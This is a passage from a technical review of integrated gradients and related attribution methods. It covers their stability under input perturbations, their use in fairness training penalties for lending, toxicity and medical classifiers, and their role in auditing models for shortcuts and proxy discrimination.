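The largest improvement is on Flower, where the overlap rises from 8.12% to 66.33%. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from these 128-by-128 images would share about 6%, so the ordinary network's overlap after the attack was close to chance. Accuracy falls from 86.76% to 82.35%, a difference of only six images in a test set of 136.

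Adversarial training alone raises the overlap on Flower to 55.87%, which is about four-fifths of the improvement. It achieves about three-quarters of the improvement on GTSRB and three-fifths on MNIST, but only a fifth on Fashion-MNIST. The attribution penalty therefore helps on every dataset, but someone who already trains adversarially may gain little from it. IG-NORM, which lacks the adversarial loss, had about the same overlap as IG-SUM-NORM on MNIST, GTSRB and Flower, but much less on Fashion-MNIST (59.22%). Its predictions were also less resistant to attacks on all four datasets.

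Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training didn't minimise the penalty well. When IG-NORM training stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was typically around 1, while the sum of absolute attributions was still between 10 and 20. They suggest that the second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the architecture itself may be unsuited to stable attributions. They also found that training became very unstable as networks got deeper, and that it failed to converge if the penalty's weight was too large. The results therefore show that training with this penalty helps, but not how stable the attributions would be if training minimised the penalty well.

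### Smoothing the network's internal features

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with a change to the network. After the first block of layers, they blur each feature map with a Gaussian filter, mix the blurred maps with learned weights and add the result to the original maps. The blur is meant to suppress small, sharp fluctuations that would otherwise reach the gradients. They trained each network with ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training plus smoothing. In one of two stability tests, they added noise to the input without changing the prediction and compared the attribution maps before and after. Adversarial training made the maps more similar than ordinary training did, and adding smoothing generally made them more similar still.

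They used relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the attributions by the change in the logits and takes the largest ratio among nearby inputs. A lower score means more stable attributions. The table gives this score for integrated gradients, along with accuracy on unaltered images. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
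|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Output stability score, Fashion-MNIST | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| Output stability score, CIFAR-10 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Output stability score, ImageNette | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

By this score, adversarial training makes integrated gradients less stable, and smoothing only partly offsets this. (For CIFAR-10, a second table in the paper gives 4.16 with smoothing, which would be better than ordinary training.) But the score can get worse even when the attributions change less. It divides the change in the attributions by the change in the logits, and adversarial training makes the logits less sensitive to small changes in the input. If the change in the attributions falls from 10% to 6% while the change in the logits falls from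 0.05 to 0.02, the score rises from 2 to 3. Adversarial training also concentrates credit on fewer pixels, and relative changes are large for pixels whose attributions are close to zero.

The loss of accuracy is clearer, at about 10 points on two datasets and nearly 30 on ImageNette with smoothing. The human ratings described earlier don't show that this loss is worth accepting for integrated gradients, because the participants saw only maps of raw gradients. Adversarial training raised their trust from 2.02 to 3.08 on a five-point scale, and adding smoothing raised it only to 3.14.

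### Larger learning rates as a cheaper alternative

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* uses a larger learning rate instead of a penalty to stabilise attributions, because explicit penalties on curvature made training about four times as slow in its tests. This might work because large learning rates favour flat minima. For example, if the loss is a parabola with curvature c in one weight, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. When ηc is greater than 2, the distance grows, so training can't settle there. The paper proves, under idealised assumptions, that flatness with respect to the weights carries over to the inputs, which makes gradients steadier.

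Its experiments with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNette support this for gradient-based attributions, and the benefit required almost no extra computation. The explicit penalty still gave the highest accuracy. The benefit often doesn't extend to maps of a transformer's attention weights, which describe how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another. The weights in a standard attention layer sum to 1. A larger learning rate can let a layer put nearly all of that weight on one part, and a small change to the input can then move it to another. Replacing standard attention with a version whose weights don't have to sum to 1 restored the benefit.

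### What the stability scores count as a change

Top-k overlap counts a top pixel as lost even if it only moves to the neighbouring position. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that this exaggerates fragility and makes random noise look like a strong attack. Their alternative, LENS, counts a top pixel as preserved if the other map has a top pixel within a set distance. For ordinary networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, allowing a shift of one pixel raised the overlap after an attack from about 40% to over 90%.

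Part of that increase is automatic, because a tolerance of one pixel lets each top pixel match any of nine positions instead of one. If two maps of a 784-pixel MNIST image each had 100 top pixels scattered at random, about 70% of them would count as preserved, compared with 13% under strict overlap. A fair report would also give the score for random maps.

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps made before and after a disturbance, and report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k overlap. But they counted an answer for top-k overlap only if the participant preferred the original map. They counted it for LENS if the participant said that the maps looked the same, that both related to the image despite their differences, or that the disturbed map was better. The survey therefore shows that many of these disturbances don't make a map look worse, but it doesn't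 show that LENS measures the change correctly.

Their results on larger data are less favorable to stability training. On Flower, adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM still improved stability under the new measure. But for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the strict overlap for integrated gradients after random noise from 0.26 to 0.19. With a tolerance of three pixels, adversarial training raised the score only from 0.71 to 0.73. DeepLIFT's strict overlap rose from 0.29 to 0.56, so the effect depends on the attribution method. Kamath and colleagues didn't report IG-SUM-NORM for ImageNet, so it's unclear whether the gains on four smaller datasets carry over to that scale.

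In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual scores mix up the stability of the attribution method with that of the network, because the attribution should change when a small change to the image greatly changes the output. They therefore compare attributions only between images that are close together and get similar logits for the predicted class, which they find by training a separate image generator for each photograph. When they replaced well-trained networks with poorly trained ones, an existing score ranked the attribution methods differently, while their score ranked them in the same order.

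Their definition of similar is loose, however, because it allows the logit to differ by up to 5. The score is also the distance between two attributions, with no adjustment for their size. Halving every attribution would halve the distance, so a method can score better just because its attributions are small. The score is therefore unsuitable for comparing integrated gradients with raw gradients, which have different units.

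### Stable attributions can be wrong

In Kiourti and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients had low stability but high fidelity, meaning that its attributions matched the effect of replacing features with baseline values. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. This measure of fidelity favours methods that multiply by the displacement from the baseline, which SmoothGrad doesn't do, so the comparison is not conclusive evidence of a general trade-off between stability and fidelity. Stability alone can't establish that attributions are correct, because an edge detector gives almost the same map for two nearly identical photographs, whatever the network does.

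An unstable attribution can also be correct. In the earlier example of counting pairs of shoes, with a baseline of no shoes, integrated gradients gives the left shoes all the credit for the 100 pairs when there are 100 left shoes and 101 right shoes. If the counts are swapped, all the credit moves to the right shoes. The output is the same and the inputs have barely changed, but each attribution correctly identifies the shoes that limited the number of pairs. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly argue that, in their attacks, the raw gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and the maps differ because the network itself is fragile.

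Chen and colleagues likewise say that a robust attribution isn't necessarily correct, although they would never trust a model whose attributions are brittle. They suggest that their training might also discourage reliance on misleading features, but they didn't test this. A visible watermark is a likely exception, because changing each pixel by 8 brightness levels can't remove it. A network can use the watermark to identify every photograph of a horse and still have stable attributions.

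Stability training also produces a different model, whose steadier attributions explain only its own predictions. A bank that has to explain a decision its current model has already made therefore can't do so by training a new one.

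## Using attributions in a fairness objective

A model with stable attributions can still give people lower scores because of their sex or race. Several fairness methods therefore include attributions in the training loss, either to reduce the attributions of particular features or to make attributions more similar across groups.

### Equal outcomes and consistent reasons

Most fairness criteria concern a model's decisions. Equalized odds, one of the most common, requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. In lending, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, and so must applicants who would default:

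P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Here Ŷ = 1 means approval, Y is the true outcome, A is the protected attribute, and a and b are any two groups. Under equalized odds, approval rates can differ between groups. If 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay, a perfect model approves those shares. It satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates.

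Neither criterion covers the reasons for a decision. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the example of a model that approves two applicants who differ only in their group, but counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. They call this procedural bias.

Differences between two groups' average attributions can cancel out in the score. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a linear model, the gap between the groups' average scores is the sum of the gaps between their average attributions for each feature. If one feature raises group A's average score by 0.30 relative to group B's and another lowers it by 0.26, the average scores differ by only 0.04. Completeness extends this result to integrated gradients in nonlinear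 models as long as all attributions use the same baseline.

An attribution penalty can apply to a feature's share of a prediction, or to the difference in that share between two people or two groups. It doesn't directly constrain error rates, which also depend on the approval threshold and on how many people in each group score near it. Developers who also want equalized odds usually add a separate term for it.

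### Reducing the influence of identity words

In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a network to detect toxic comments, using about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. Integrated gradients attributed most of the high score to the word "gay".

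Their remedy follows the general recipe for attribution penalties. For each comment, the loss is

cross-entropy + λ × Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the attribution of word i for the toxicity probability and tᵢ is its target. The target is 0 for words on a list of identity terms. For every other word, the target equals the word's current attribution, so the word adds nothing to the penalty. Liu and Avci chose λ = 1,000,000. At that weight, an attribution of just 0.001 for one identity word adds 1 to the loss.

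When the program differentiates the penalty, it treats the embeddings along the path as constants, so training cannot lower the penalty by directly moving them towards the baseline. The embeddings still change through the cross-entropy term as the rest of the network adapts. In the ordinary network, the ten nearest neighbours of "gay" were nearly all insults and swear words. After training with the penalty, its nearest neighbour was the padding symbol used to fill up short comments.

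With the penalty, "I am gay" scored 0.141 and "I am straight" 0.144. For a broader test, Liu and Avci inserted identity terms into harmless and toxic sentence templates. They measured disparity by adding up the absolute differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, and did the same for false negatives. The table also gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the model flags.

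| | Ordinary training | Identity words replaced by one token | Attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive disparity, template sentences | 2.77 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| False-negative disparity, template sentences | 3.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| F1, all Wikipedia comments | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.752 |
| F1, Wikipedia comments with identity words | 0.692 | 0.528 | 0.697 |

Replacing every identity word with the same token removes the disparity, because sentences that differed only in that word become identical. But it made the classifier worse on real comments, perhaps because the words also carry useful information. The attribution penalty nearly removed the disparity without this drop in performance. Giving more weight to training comments that contain identity words did not work and left disparities of 2.90 and 3.06.

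The template test is good evidence because it changes the identity word and runs the model again, instead of relying on the attribution that training had suppressed. But the templates were written by hand and are much simpler than real comments. Liu and Avci also acknowledge that the classifier now overlooks identity words even when someone uses them as insults, and that someone has to list the identity words.

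Training took 1 minute without the penalty, 30 minutes with the penalty at 50 path steps, and 6 minutes at 10 steps. Developers can also apply the penalty to a model that is already trained. Two more passes through the data reduced the disparities to 0.00 and 0.19, although F1 on all comments fell slightly, to 0.720.

A later study supports the general approach but not the need for integrated gradients. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) trained hate-speech classifiers with penalties on the attributions to identity words, which they computed with several methods. The penalties consistently narrowed the gaps in false-negative rates between groups defined by race, gender or religion, mostly with little loss of accuracy. The researchers tested integrated gradients only for racial bias in one model, BERT, because the method took so much time and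 memory. Of the less demanding methods, they recommend the raw gradient times the input and methods based on attention weights.

Wang and colleagues chose the penalty weight using a score that combines accuracy and fairness. They think this explains why their results were better than those of an earlier study that tuned for accuracy alone. The attributions were a poor guide to which model was fairest. A more reliable test was to swap the identity words in a few hundred validation comments and measure how much the predictions changed.

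### Proxies for a protected attribute

Making a protected attribute's own attribution zero doesn't remove information about it from the other features. A feature that carries such information is called a proxy. In the United States, a postcode can be a proxy for race because of residential segregation and redlining, the historical practice of denying loans in mainly Black neighbourhoods. Occupation and education can be proxies too.

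Suppose that past decisions gave members of one group 2 extra points, and a linear model learns to reproduce them. Half of the applicants belong to that group, and a yes-or-no proxy matches group membership for 90% of people in both groups. If a penalty forces the weight on group membership to 0, its attribution is also 0, and the best remaining weight on the proxy is 1.6. The proxy averages 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other, so the groups' average scores still differ by 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 points, nearly two-thirds of the original gap.

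A developer could put known proxies on the list too, but many features are partly proxies and partly legitimate evidence. Other penalties compare attributions across groups, so they don't need such a list.

### Comparing one person with two group averages

Popoola and Sheppard proposed Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG) in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*. It explains the same prediction against the average member of each group and penalises the difference. For two groups, a training step works as follows:

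1. For each combination of group and true label, update a running average of the features. These four averages are the baselines.
2. For each person in the batch, take the two baselines with that person's true label, one per group, and compute integrated gradients for the logit from each. Popoola and Sheppard typically use 8 to 16 path steps.
3. Scale both attribution vectors to length 1, so that only the relative importance of the features counts.
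4. Take the distance between the two vectors as the penalty, and average it over the people with each label.
5. Add the penalty to the prediction loss and a term for equalized odds, then update the model while holding the baselines fixed.

(The paper's text defines length in step 3 as the square root of the sum of squares, but its pseudocode uses the sum of absolute values.)

The tests used four standard datasets, covering credit risk in Germany, reoffending by American defendants (COMPAS), income in the American census (Adult) and responses to a bank's marketing. The equalized-odds gap in the table is the difference in true-positive rates plus the difference in false-positive rates. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for the full method.

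| Data | GCIG disparity | Equalized-odds gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.538 → 0.534 |

The disparity fell by about two-thirds or more on every dataset, but training minimised this quantity, so the result mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The equalized-odds gap fell substantially only on German Credit, and the separate equalized-odds term may have caused that drop.

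Across 140 trained models, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.244. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that equalized odds doesn't guarantee consistent reasoning. The conclusion is plausible, but a measure unrelated to fairness could correlate just as weakly.

The COMPAS results also conflict with each other. In the main comparison, the model without fairness terms has a disparity of 0.193. In a separate experiment that adds the terms one at a time, a model trained for prediction alone has a disparity of 0.030, which is lower than the full method's 0.034 in the main comparison. Adding the GCIG penalty alone reduced the disparity there only to 0.028, and adding both fairness terms reduced it to 0.023. The F1 of 0.967 is also suspicious, since an ordinary network in another study predicted reoffending on COMPAS with only 68% accuracy. One of the features may have revealed whether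 the person reoffended.

### Two ways to remove the disparity

A linear model shows what the GCIG penalty can and can't detect. Let the logit be 2x₁ + x₂. Among people with the same true label, the average features are (0, 0) in group A and (1, 0) in group B, so only x₁ is linked to the group. For a person with features (2, 1), the attributions are (4, 1) with group A's average as the baseline and (2, 1) with group B's. Scaled to length 1, they become (0.970, 0.243) and (0.894, 0.447), which are 0.218 apart.

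The model applies the same formula to everyone, yet the penalty isn't 0. The table shows what happens as the weights change.

| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Attributions from A's average | Attributions from B's average | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.320 |
| 2 and 1 | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.218 |
| 4 and 1 | (8, 1) | (4, 1) | 0.121 |
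| 2 and 0 | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |

Setting the weight on either x₁ or x₂ to 0 removes the disparity. Removing x₁ is the intended result, but removing x₂ leaves a model that relies entirely on the feature linked to the group. That model gives people in group B logits 2 points higher on average than people in group A with the same true label, so it would normally violate equalized odds. When the weights start at 2 and 1, the penalty for this person pushes the model in the wrong direction, because a small increase in the weight on x₁ lowers the distance.

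Scaling the attributions makes this possible. By completeness, the attributions from A's average sum to the person's logit minus the logit at A's average, and likewise for B. The two sums therefore differ by the gap between the average members' logits. With weights of 2 and 1, the sums are 5 and 3, and the average members' logits are 0 and 2. Unscaled attributions could match only if the model gave both average members the same logit. Scaling discards information about the gap between those logits, but without scaling, a model could lower the penalty by shrinking all its logits.

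Popoola and Sheppard, who introduced GCIG, identify another problem that applies to it in a later paper, *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026). They compare an applicant who earns $60,000, from a group that averages $50,000, with one who earns $62,000, from a group that averages $55,000. If each applicant's baseline is their own group's average, their incomes are $10,000 and $7,000 above baseline, so the richer applicant gets less credit for income even from a model that treats income identically in both groups. They conclude that using different baselines confuses differences between groups with discrimination by the model. With a shared baseline of $50,000, the incomes are $10,000 and $12,000 above baseline, so the richer applicant is also further above it.

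### Comparing similar people

The later method, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), therefore compares two people's attributions using a shared baseline. For each person in the training data, it finds someone in the other group with the same true label and the most similar financial features. It computes integrated gradients for both, using the average of people with the first person's group and label as the baseline. It then scales each result to length 1 and penalises the squared distance between them.

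CEC matches people only on financial features, which is important for detecting proxies because it lets their postcodes differ. Matching on every feature would tend to pair people with similar postcodes, so their attributions could agree even if the model relied on postcodes. But a domain expert has to decide which features are legitimate grounds for a loan. Scaling is also still a drawback, because in a linear model that uses only one feature, two people on the same side of the baseline get identical scaled attributions, however far apart their scores are.

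CEC's results on German Credit show why fairness scores need a check against trivial solutions. With the CEC penalty and no equalized-odds term, the equalized-odds gap was exactly 0 and F1 was 0.8235. A model that approves everyone would produce the same figures. In this dataset, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good credit risks, so approving every applicant gives a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 0.7 × 1 / 1.7 = 0.8235. It also gives both groups the same error rates, which makes the gap 0. Popoola and Sheppard take the zero gap as a sign that consistent reasoning leads naturally to fair outcomes, though they also found nearly constant predictions at higher penalty weights.

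The result on Adult is more encouraging. The full method, which includes an equalized-odds term, halved the equalized-odds gap from 0.124 to 0.062. AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, fell from 0.907 to 0.876. There is no comparison with a version that lacks the attribution penalty, so it's unclear how much the penalty contributed.

*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also matches similar people across groups, but it penalises differences between their raw gradients. This only doubled the training time. However, raw gradients omit the displacement, so the penalty would miss direct discrimination in a linear model's logit, which has the same slopes for everyone even if the model subtracts 5 points for being a woman.

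Wang and colleagues checked the result with SHAP, a different attribution method from the one in the loss. The average score over seven datasets rose from 0.158 to 0.917, where 1 means that matched people's attributions are statistically indistinguishable. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5%, and the average gap in rates of positive predictions fell from 0.191 to 0.122. On COMPAS, however, that gap rose from 0.239 to 0.261, even though the attributions became more consistent.

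Their artificial dataset shows why a gap in positive predictions between groups can remain after applying the penalty. It contains a protected attribute, a noisy proxy for it, and two legitimate features. The true outcome is positive for about 65% of one group and 35% of the other. The penalty reduced the gap from 0.336 to 0.222. A model that ignores both the attribute and the proxy satisfies equalized odds, but with the same 87.2% accuracy it would still have a gap of about 0.30 × (2 × 0.872 − 1) = 0.22. The remaining gap therefore reflects different outcome rates in the data.

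Conversely, when Wang and colleagues used three established methods to train networks for equal rates of positive predictions across groups, the protected attribute began to count in favour of the disadvantaged group, offsetting the bias in the data. Whether this is an acceptable correction or a new unfairness is a legal and ethical question that can't be answered from the attributions.

### Comparing whole groups

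Özbulak and colleagues penalise differences between groups' average attributions instead of matching individuals. In their medical image classifiers, an encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and a linear final layer turns the list into a score. The attribution of each number is its value times its weight, which equals integrated gradients for the final layer with a baseline of zero. Among images with the same true label, the penalty adds up the absolute differences between each group's average attributions and the overall averages.

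Since the differences sum to the gap in average scores, this total can't be smaller than the gap. A penalty of 0 therefore guarantees equal average scores for people with the same label, though not equal error rates. In the linear example above, with a baseline of zero, the groups' average attributions are (0, 0) and (2, 0). Dropping x₂ doesn't change them, so the shortcut that satisfies GCIG doesn't reduce this penalty. But the penalty discourages the use of every feature whose average differs between the groups, even one that is good medical evidence.

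Özbulak and colleagues added the penalty to three existing methods for equalized odds and tested it on skin lesions in women and men, and on glaucoma in Asian, Black and white patients. At nearly the same accuracy, the best equalized-odds gap was 9.0 to 38.7% smaller with the penalty. This difference is more informative than a fall in the penalty itself.

The comparison still gives the new method an advantage. Özbulak and colleagues tried five settings for each existing method and 25 for each combined method, then picked the best results on the test data. Trying more settings makes a good result more likely, so part of the improvement may come from selection. The penalty also covers only the final layer, so an encoder could merge the differences of +0.30 and −0.26 from the earlier example into a single number, and the penalty would measure only 0.04.

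*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* pursues another kind of fairness, in which explanations are equally good for all groups. It measures how well integrated gradients agree with the words that people marked as evidence of hate speech, and compares the average agreement for posts about each of eight groups. Training with the marked words and an adversary reduced the gap between the best and worst averages from 0.058 to 0.030, on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversary is a small network trained to identify the group from the classifier's internal representation, while the classifier is trained to prevent this. The adversary alone reduced the gap to 0.036, and the marked words alone reduced it to 0.052.

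Integrated gradients was used only to measure this result and wasn't part of the loss, so training couldn't lower the gap by optimising the measure directly. But a smaller gap in explanation quality doesn't show that the predictions are equally accurate for every group.

### Checking a model after training with a penalty

Penalizing an attribution during training can make it less useful as a test for bias. In the 2025 hate-speech study, integrated gradients became worse at identifying biased predictions after models were trained with gradient-based penalties. Removing the identity words and measuring the change in output still identified biased predictions well.

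A developer who uses one of these penalties should therefore measure its effect in other ways:

- Report error rates for each group on new data, along with the share of positive decisions, which reveals a model that approves everyone.
- Change the protected attribute or the identity words and run the model again. Where possible, change known proxies with them, since a postcode can keep its effect after the model stops using race.
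- Train a control without the attribution penalty but with the same equalized-odds term, alongside the raw-gradient control described earlier.
- Give every method the same number of settings, and choose among them on validation data.

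## Auditing a trained model for faults and unfair treatment

An auditor usually receives a finished model and has to find its faults. Attributions can reveal patterns that accuracy figures don't show. In 2017, for example, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed the two faults mentioned earlier: the name "charles" pushed a question classifier towards "yes or no", and a chemistry network gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours.

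They confirmed only the second of these faults. Several exact ties were unlikely to be a coincidence, so they inspected the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. More training data couldn't have fixed this, because the network had no way to tell those atoms apart. They report no such check for "charles". A simple one would be to put the name into a question such as "when did charles oakley retire?" and see whether the network still predicts a yes-or-no answer. Without a check like this, the attribution only suggests a possible fault.

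### Confirming a suspected shortcut

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network in the same way. The 408 positive training images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore separated the classes perfectly. On X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the network lost half its predictive performance.

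To find out what the network was using, they computed expected gradients, with negative training images as baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. These markers differed in style between the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies them by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Their p-values imply that no random patch lowered the positive image's score as much, and that only four raised the negative image's score more.

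They also noticed that shoulders tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulder region of a negative image to its top corners raised the log odds by 6.57. These tests used individual images, so they show that the shortcuts exist but not how often the shortcuts determine a prediction. The drop in performance at other hospitals suggests that shortcuts affect many predictions, but it doesn't show which shortcuts are responsible.

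An unexpected attribution can also come from a fault in the attribution method. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) tested for such faults by labelling real molecules according to 16 invented rules for protein binding. One rule required a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group. A network trained on these labels classified new molecules almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. But integrated gradients scored only 0.7 at ranking the atoms named in the rule above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

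McCloskey and colleagues then altered the atoms that had received undeserved credit. In one molecule, this lowered the predicted probability of binding from 0.97 to 0.20, even though the molecule still obeyed the rule. The network had therefore learned something other than the rule, and the attribution had helped to locate the error. They found at least one such molecule for every rule where the attributions scored poorly. They didn't compare these alterations with random ones, as the X-ray study did.

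They propose using the same procedure to test a real hypothesis about binding. A chemist relabels an existing dataset according to the hypothesis, trains a network on the new labels and checks whether the attributions recover the supposed binding group. For the protein ADRB2, the network reached an AUC of 1.0 but an attribution score of 0.11. The attributions consistently highlighted only the charged nitrogen, one part of the group. The network could succeed on this dataset without learning the whole rule, and a molecule altered to break the rule still scored 0.995.

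Their baseline was a blank molecule. To make the model's prediction for it neutral, they filled two-thirds of each training batch in the 16-rule experiment with blank molecules, half labelled as binding and half as not binding. An auditor of a finished model can't change the training data, so they have to look for a baseline that already gets a neutral prediction.

### Faults that nobody suspects

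Finding a shortcut is harder when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They marked one class of training images with a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the mark to images of other classes made it predict the marked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

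The attribution methods, including integrated gradients, could detect the tag and the stripes when the auditor knew about them and used images that contained them, but they were less effective for the blurred background. On images without the mark, the maps from faulty and normal networks were too similar to expose the problem, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

The methods also raised false alarms by highlighting marks that a normal network didn't rely on. Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) similarly report in *Xplain* that integrated gradients can still highlight a planted patch after it has moved to where it no longer changes the prediction. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the common assumption that strongly attributed features are informative for the task, and argues that attributions depend on how much a feature stands out.

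Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog classifier was fit for use. No type of explanation helped participants spot the faulty models if they hadn't heard about possible marks. Among those who had, only a method that tests for named concepts helped, and only when the marks were visible. The experiment used SmoothGrad as its attribution method, so the result may not fully apply to integrated gradients.

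An auditor should therefore begin by listing possible shortcuts, based on how the data were collected. For each one, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected mark and computing the attribution for the class associated with it. A swap with random controls, as in the X-ray study, can then separate real shortcuts from false alarms.

### Comparing the model with one that predicts the protected attribute

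Unfair treatment can be harder to see in an attribution, because the protected attribute may not be among the features, yet a model can still infer it from proxies. *fAux* (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test for this, which estimates how much a person's prediction would change if their protected attribute and the features that depend on it changed.

Let F be the audited model and c the protected attribute. A fair prediction should satisfy |∂F/∂c| ≤ δ, where δ is a small tolerance. Since c affects the prediction only through the features, the chain rule gives

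∂F/∂c = Σᵢ (∂F/∂xᵢ) × (∂xᵢ/∂c)

The auditor can compute the first factor, which is the gradient of the audited model. The second is unknown, because it describes how the features respond to the protected attribute in the world. Castiglione and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. Train an auxiliary model A that predicts c from the same features. For a small change Δx in the features, the predicted attribute changes by Δc ≈ ∇A · Δx, the dot product of the auxiliary gradient and the change.
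2. Many different changes in the features produce the same Δc. Choose the shortest, which points along the auxiliary gradient: Δx = Δc × ∇A / |∇A|². Putting this into step 1 gives back Δc.
3. Divide by Δc to get the estimate ∂x/∂c ≈ ∇A / |∇A|², and put it into the chain rule.

The result is the score for one protected attribute:

score = (∇F · ∇A) / |∇A|²

With several protected attributes, the test uses the largest score, ignoring sign.

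Suppose the audited model's gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and the auxiliary gradient is (0.6, 0). The dot product is 0.18 and the squared length is 0.36, so the score is 0.5. A feature change that raises the predicted attribute by 0.1 would raise the audited model's output by 0.05. The second feature doesn't affect the score, even though the audited model responds to it more strongly, because it carries no information about the protected attribute.

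The shortest change is a convenient choice, but the protected attribute needn't affect people's features in that way. Which change is shortest also depends on the features' units. With an audited gradient of (0.3, 0) and an auxiliary gradient of (0.6, 0.6), the score is 0.25. Converting the first feature from centimetres to millimetres divides its slope in both models by ten, and the score drops to 0.005, although neither model has changed. The features therefore need comparable scales before the test.

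### What happens when a model saturates

The score depends on gradients at a single input, so saturation in either model can ruin it. Castiglione and colleagues therefore tried two variants, one of which scales both gradients to length 1 and takes their dot product. The table compares this variant with the original score.

| | Audited gradient | Auxiliary gradient | Original score | Normalised score |
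|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model saturated | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Audited model saturated | (0.003, 0.004) | (0.6, 0) | 0.005 | 0.6 |
| Auxiliary model saturated | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.0006, 0) | 500 | 0.6 |

When the audited model saturates, the score falls towards 0 and the test misses the unfairness. The score can also become huge and raise a false alarm if the auxiliary model saturates. This false alarm can easily happen, since an auxiliary model that predicts someone's group with near certainty has a gradient near 0. Castiglione and colleagues' introductory diagram shows a point with a small auxiliary gradient as fair, but the formula gives the opposite result.

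Normalising avoids both errors here by discarding the lengths of the gradients, but the length of the audited gradient can matter. A model that barely responds to any feature treats everyone almost alike, yet it can get a normalised score of 0.6.

The other variant replaces both gradients with integrated gradients, which Castiglione and colleagues describe as a "smoothed gradient signal". With a single feature, the displacement from baseline to input cancels, so the score is the change in the audited model's output between those two points divided by the change in the auxiliary model's output. If the audited model's output goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and the auxiliary model's from 0.05 to 0.95, the score is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67, even if both models are flat at the input.

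If the auxiliary model gives nearly the same prediction for the baseline and the input, the ratio's denominator is close to 0 and the false alarms return. A baseline from the other group would usually avoid this, but neither the paper nor its appendix states which baseline or how many steps the experiments used.

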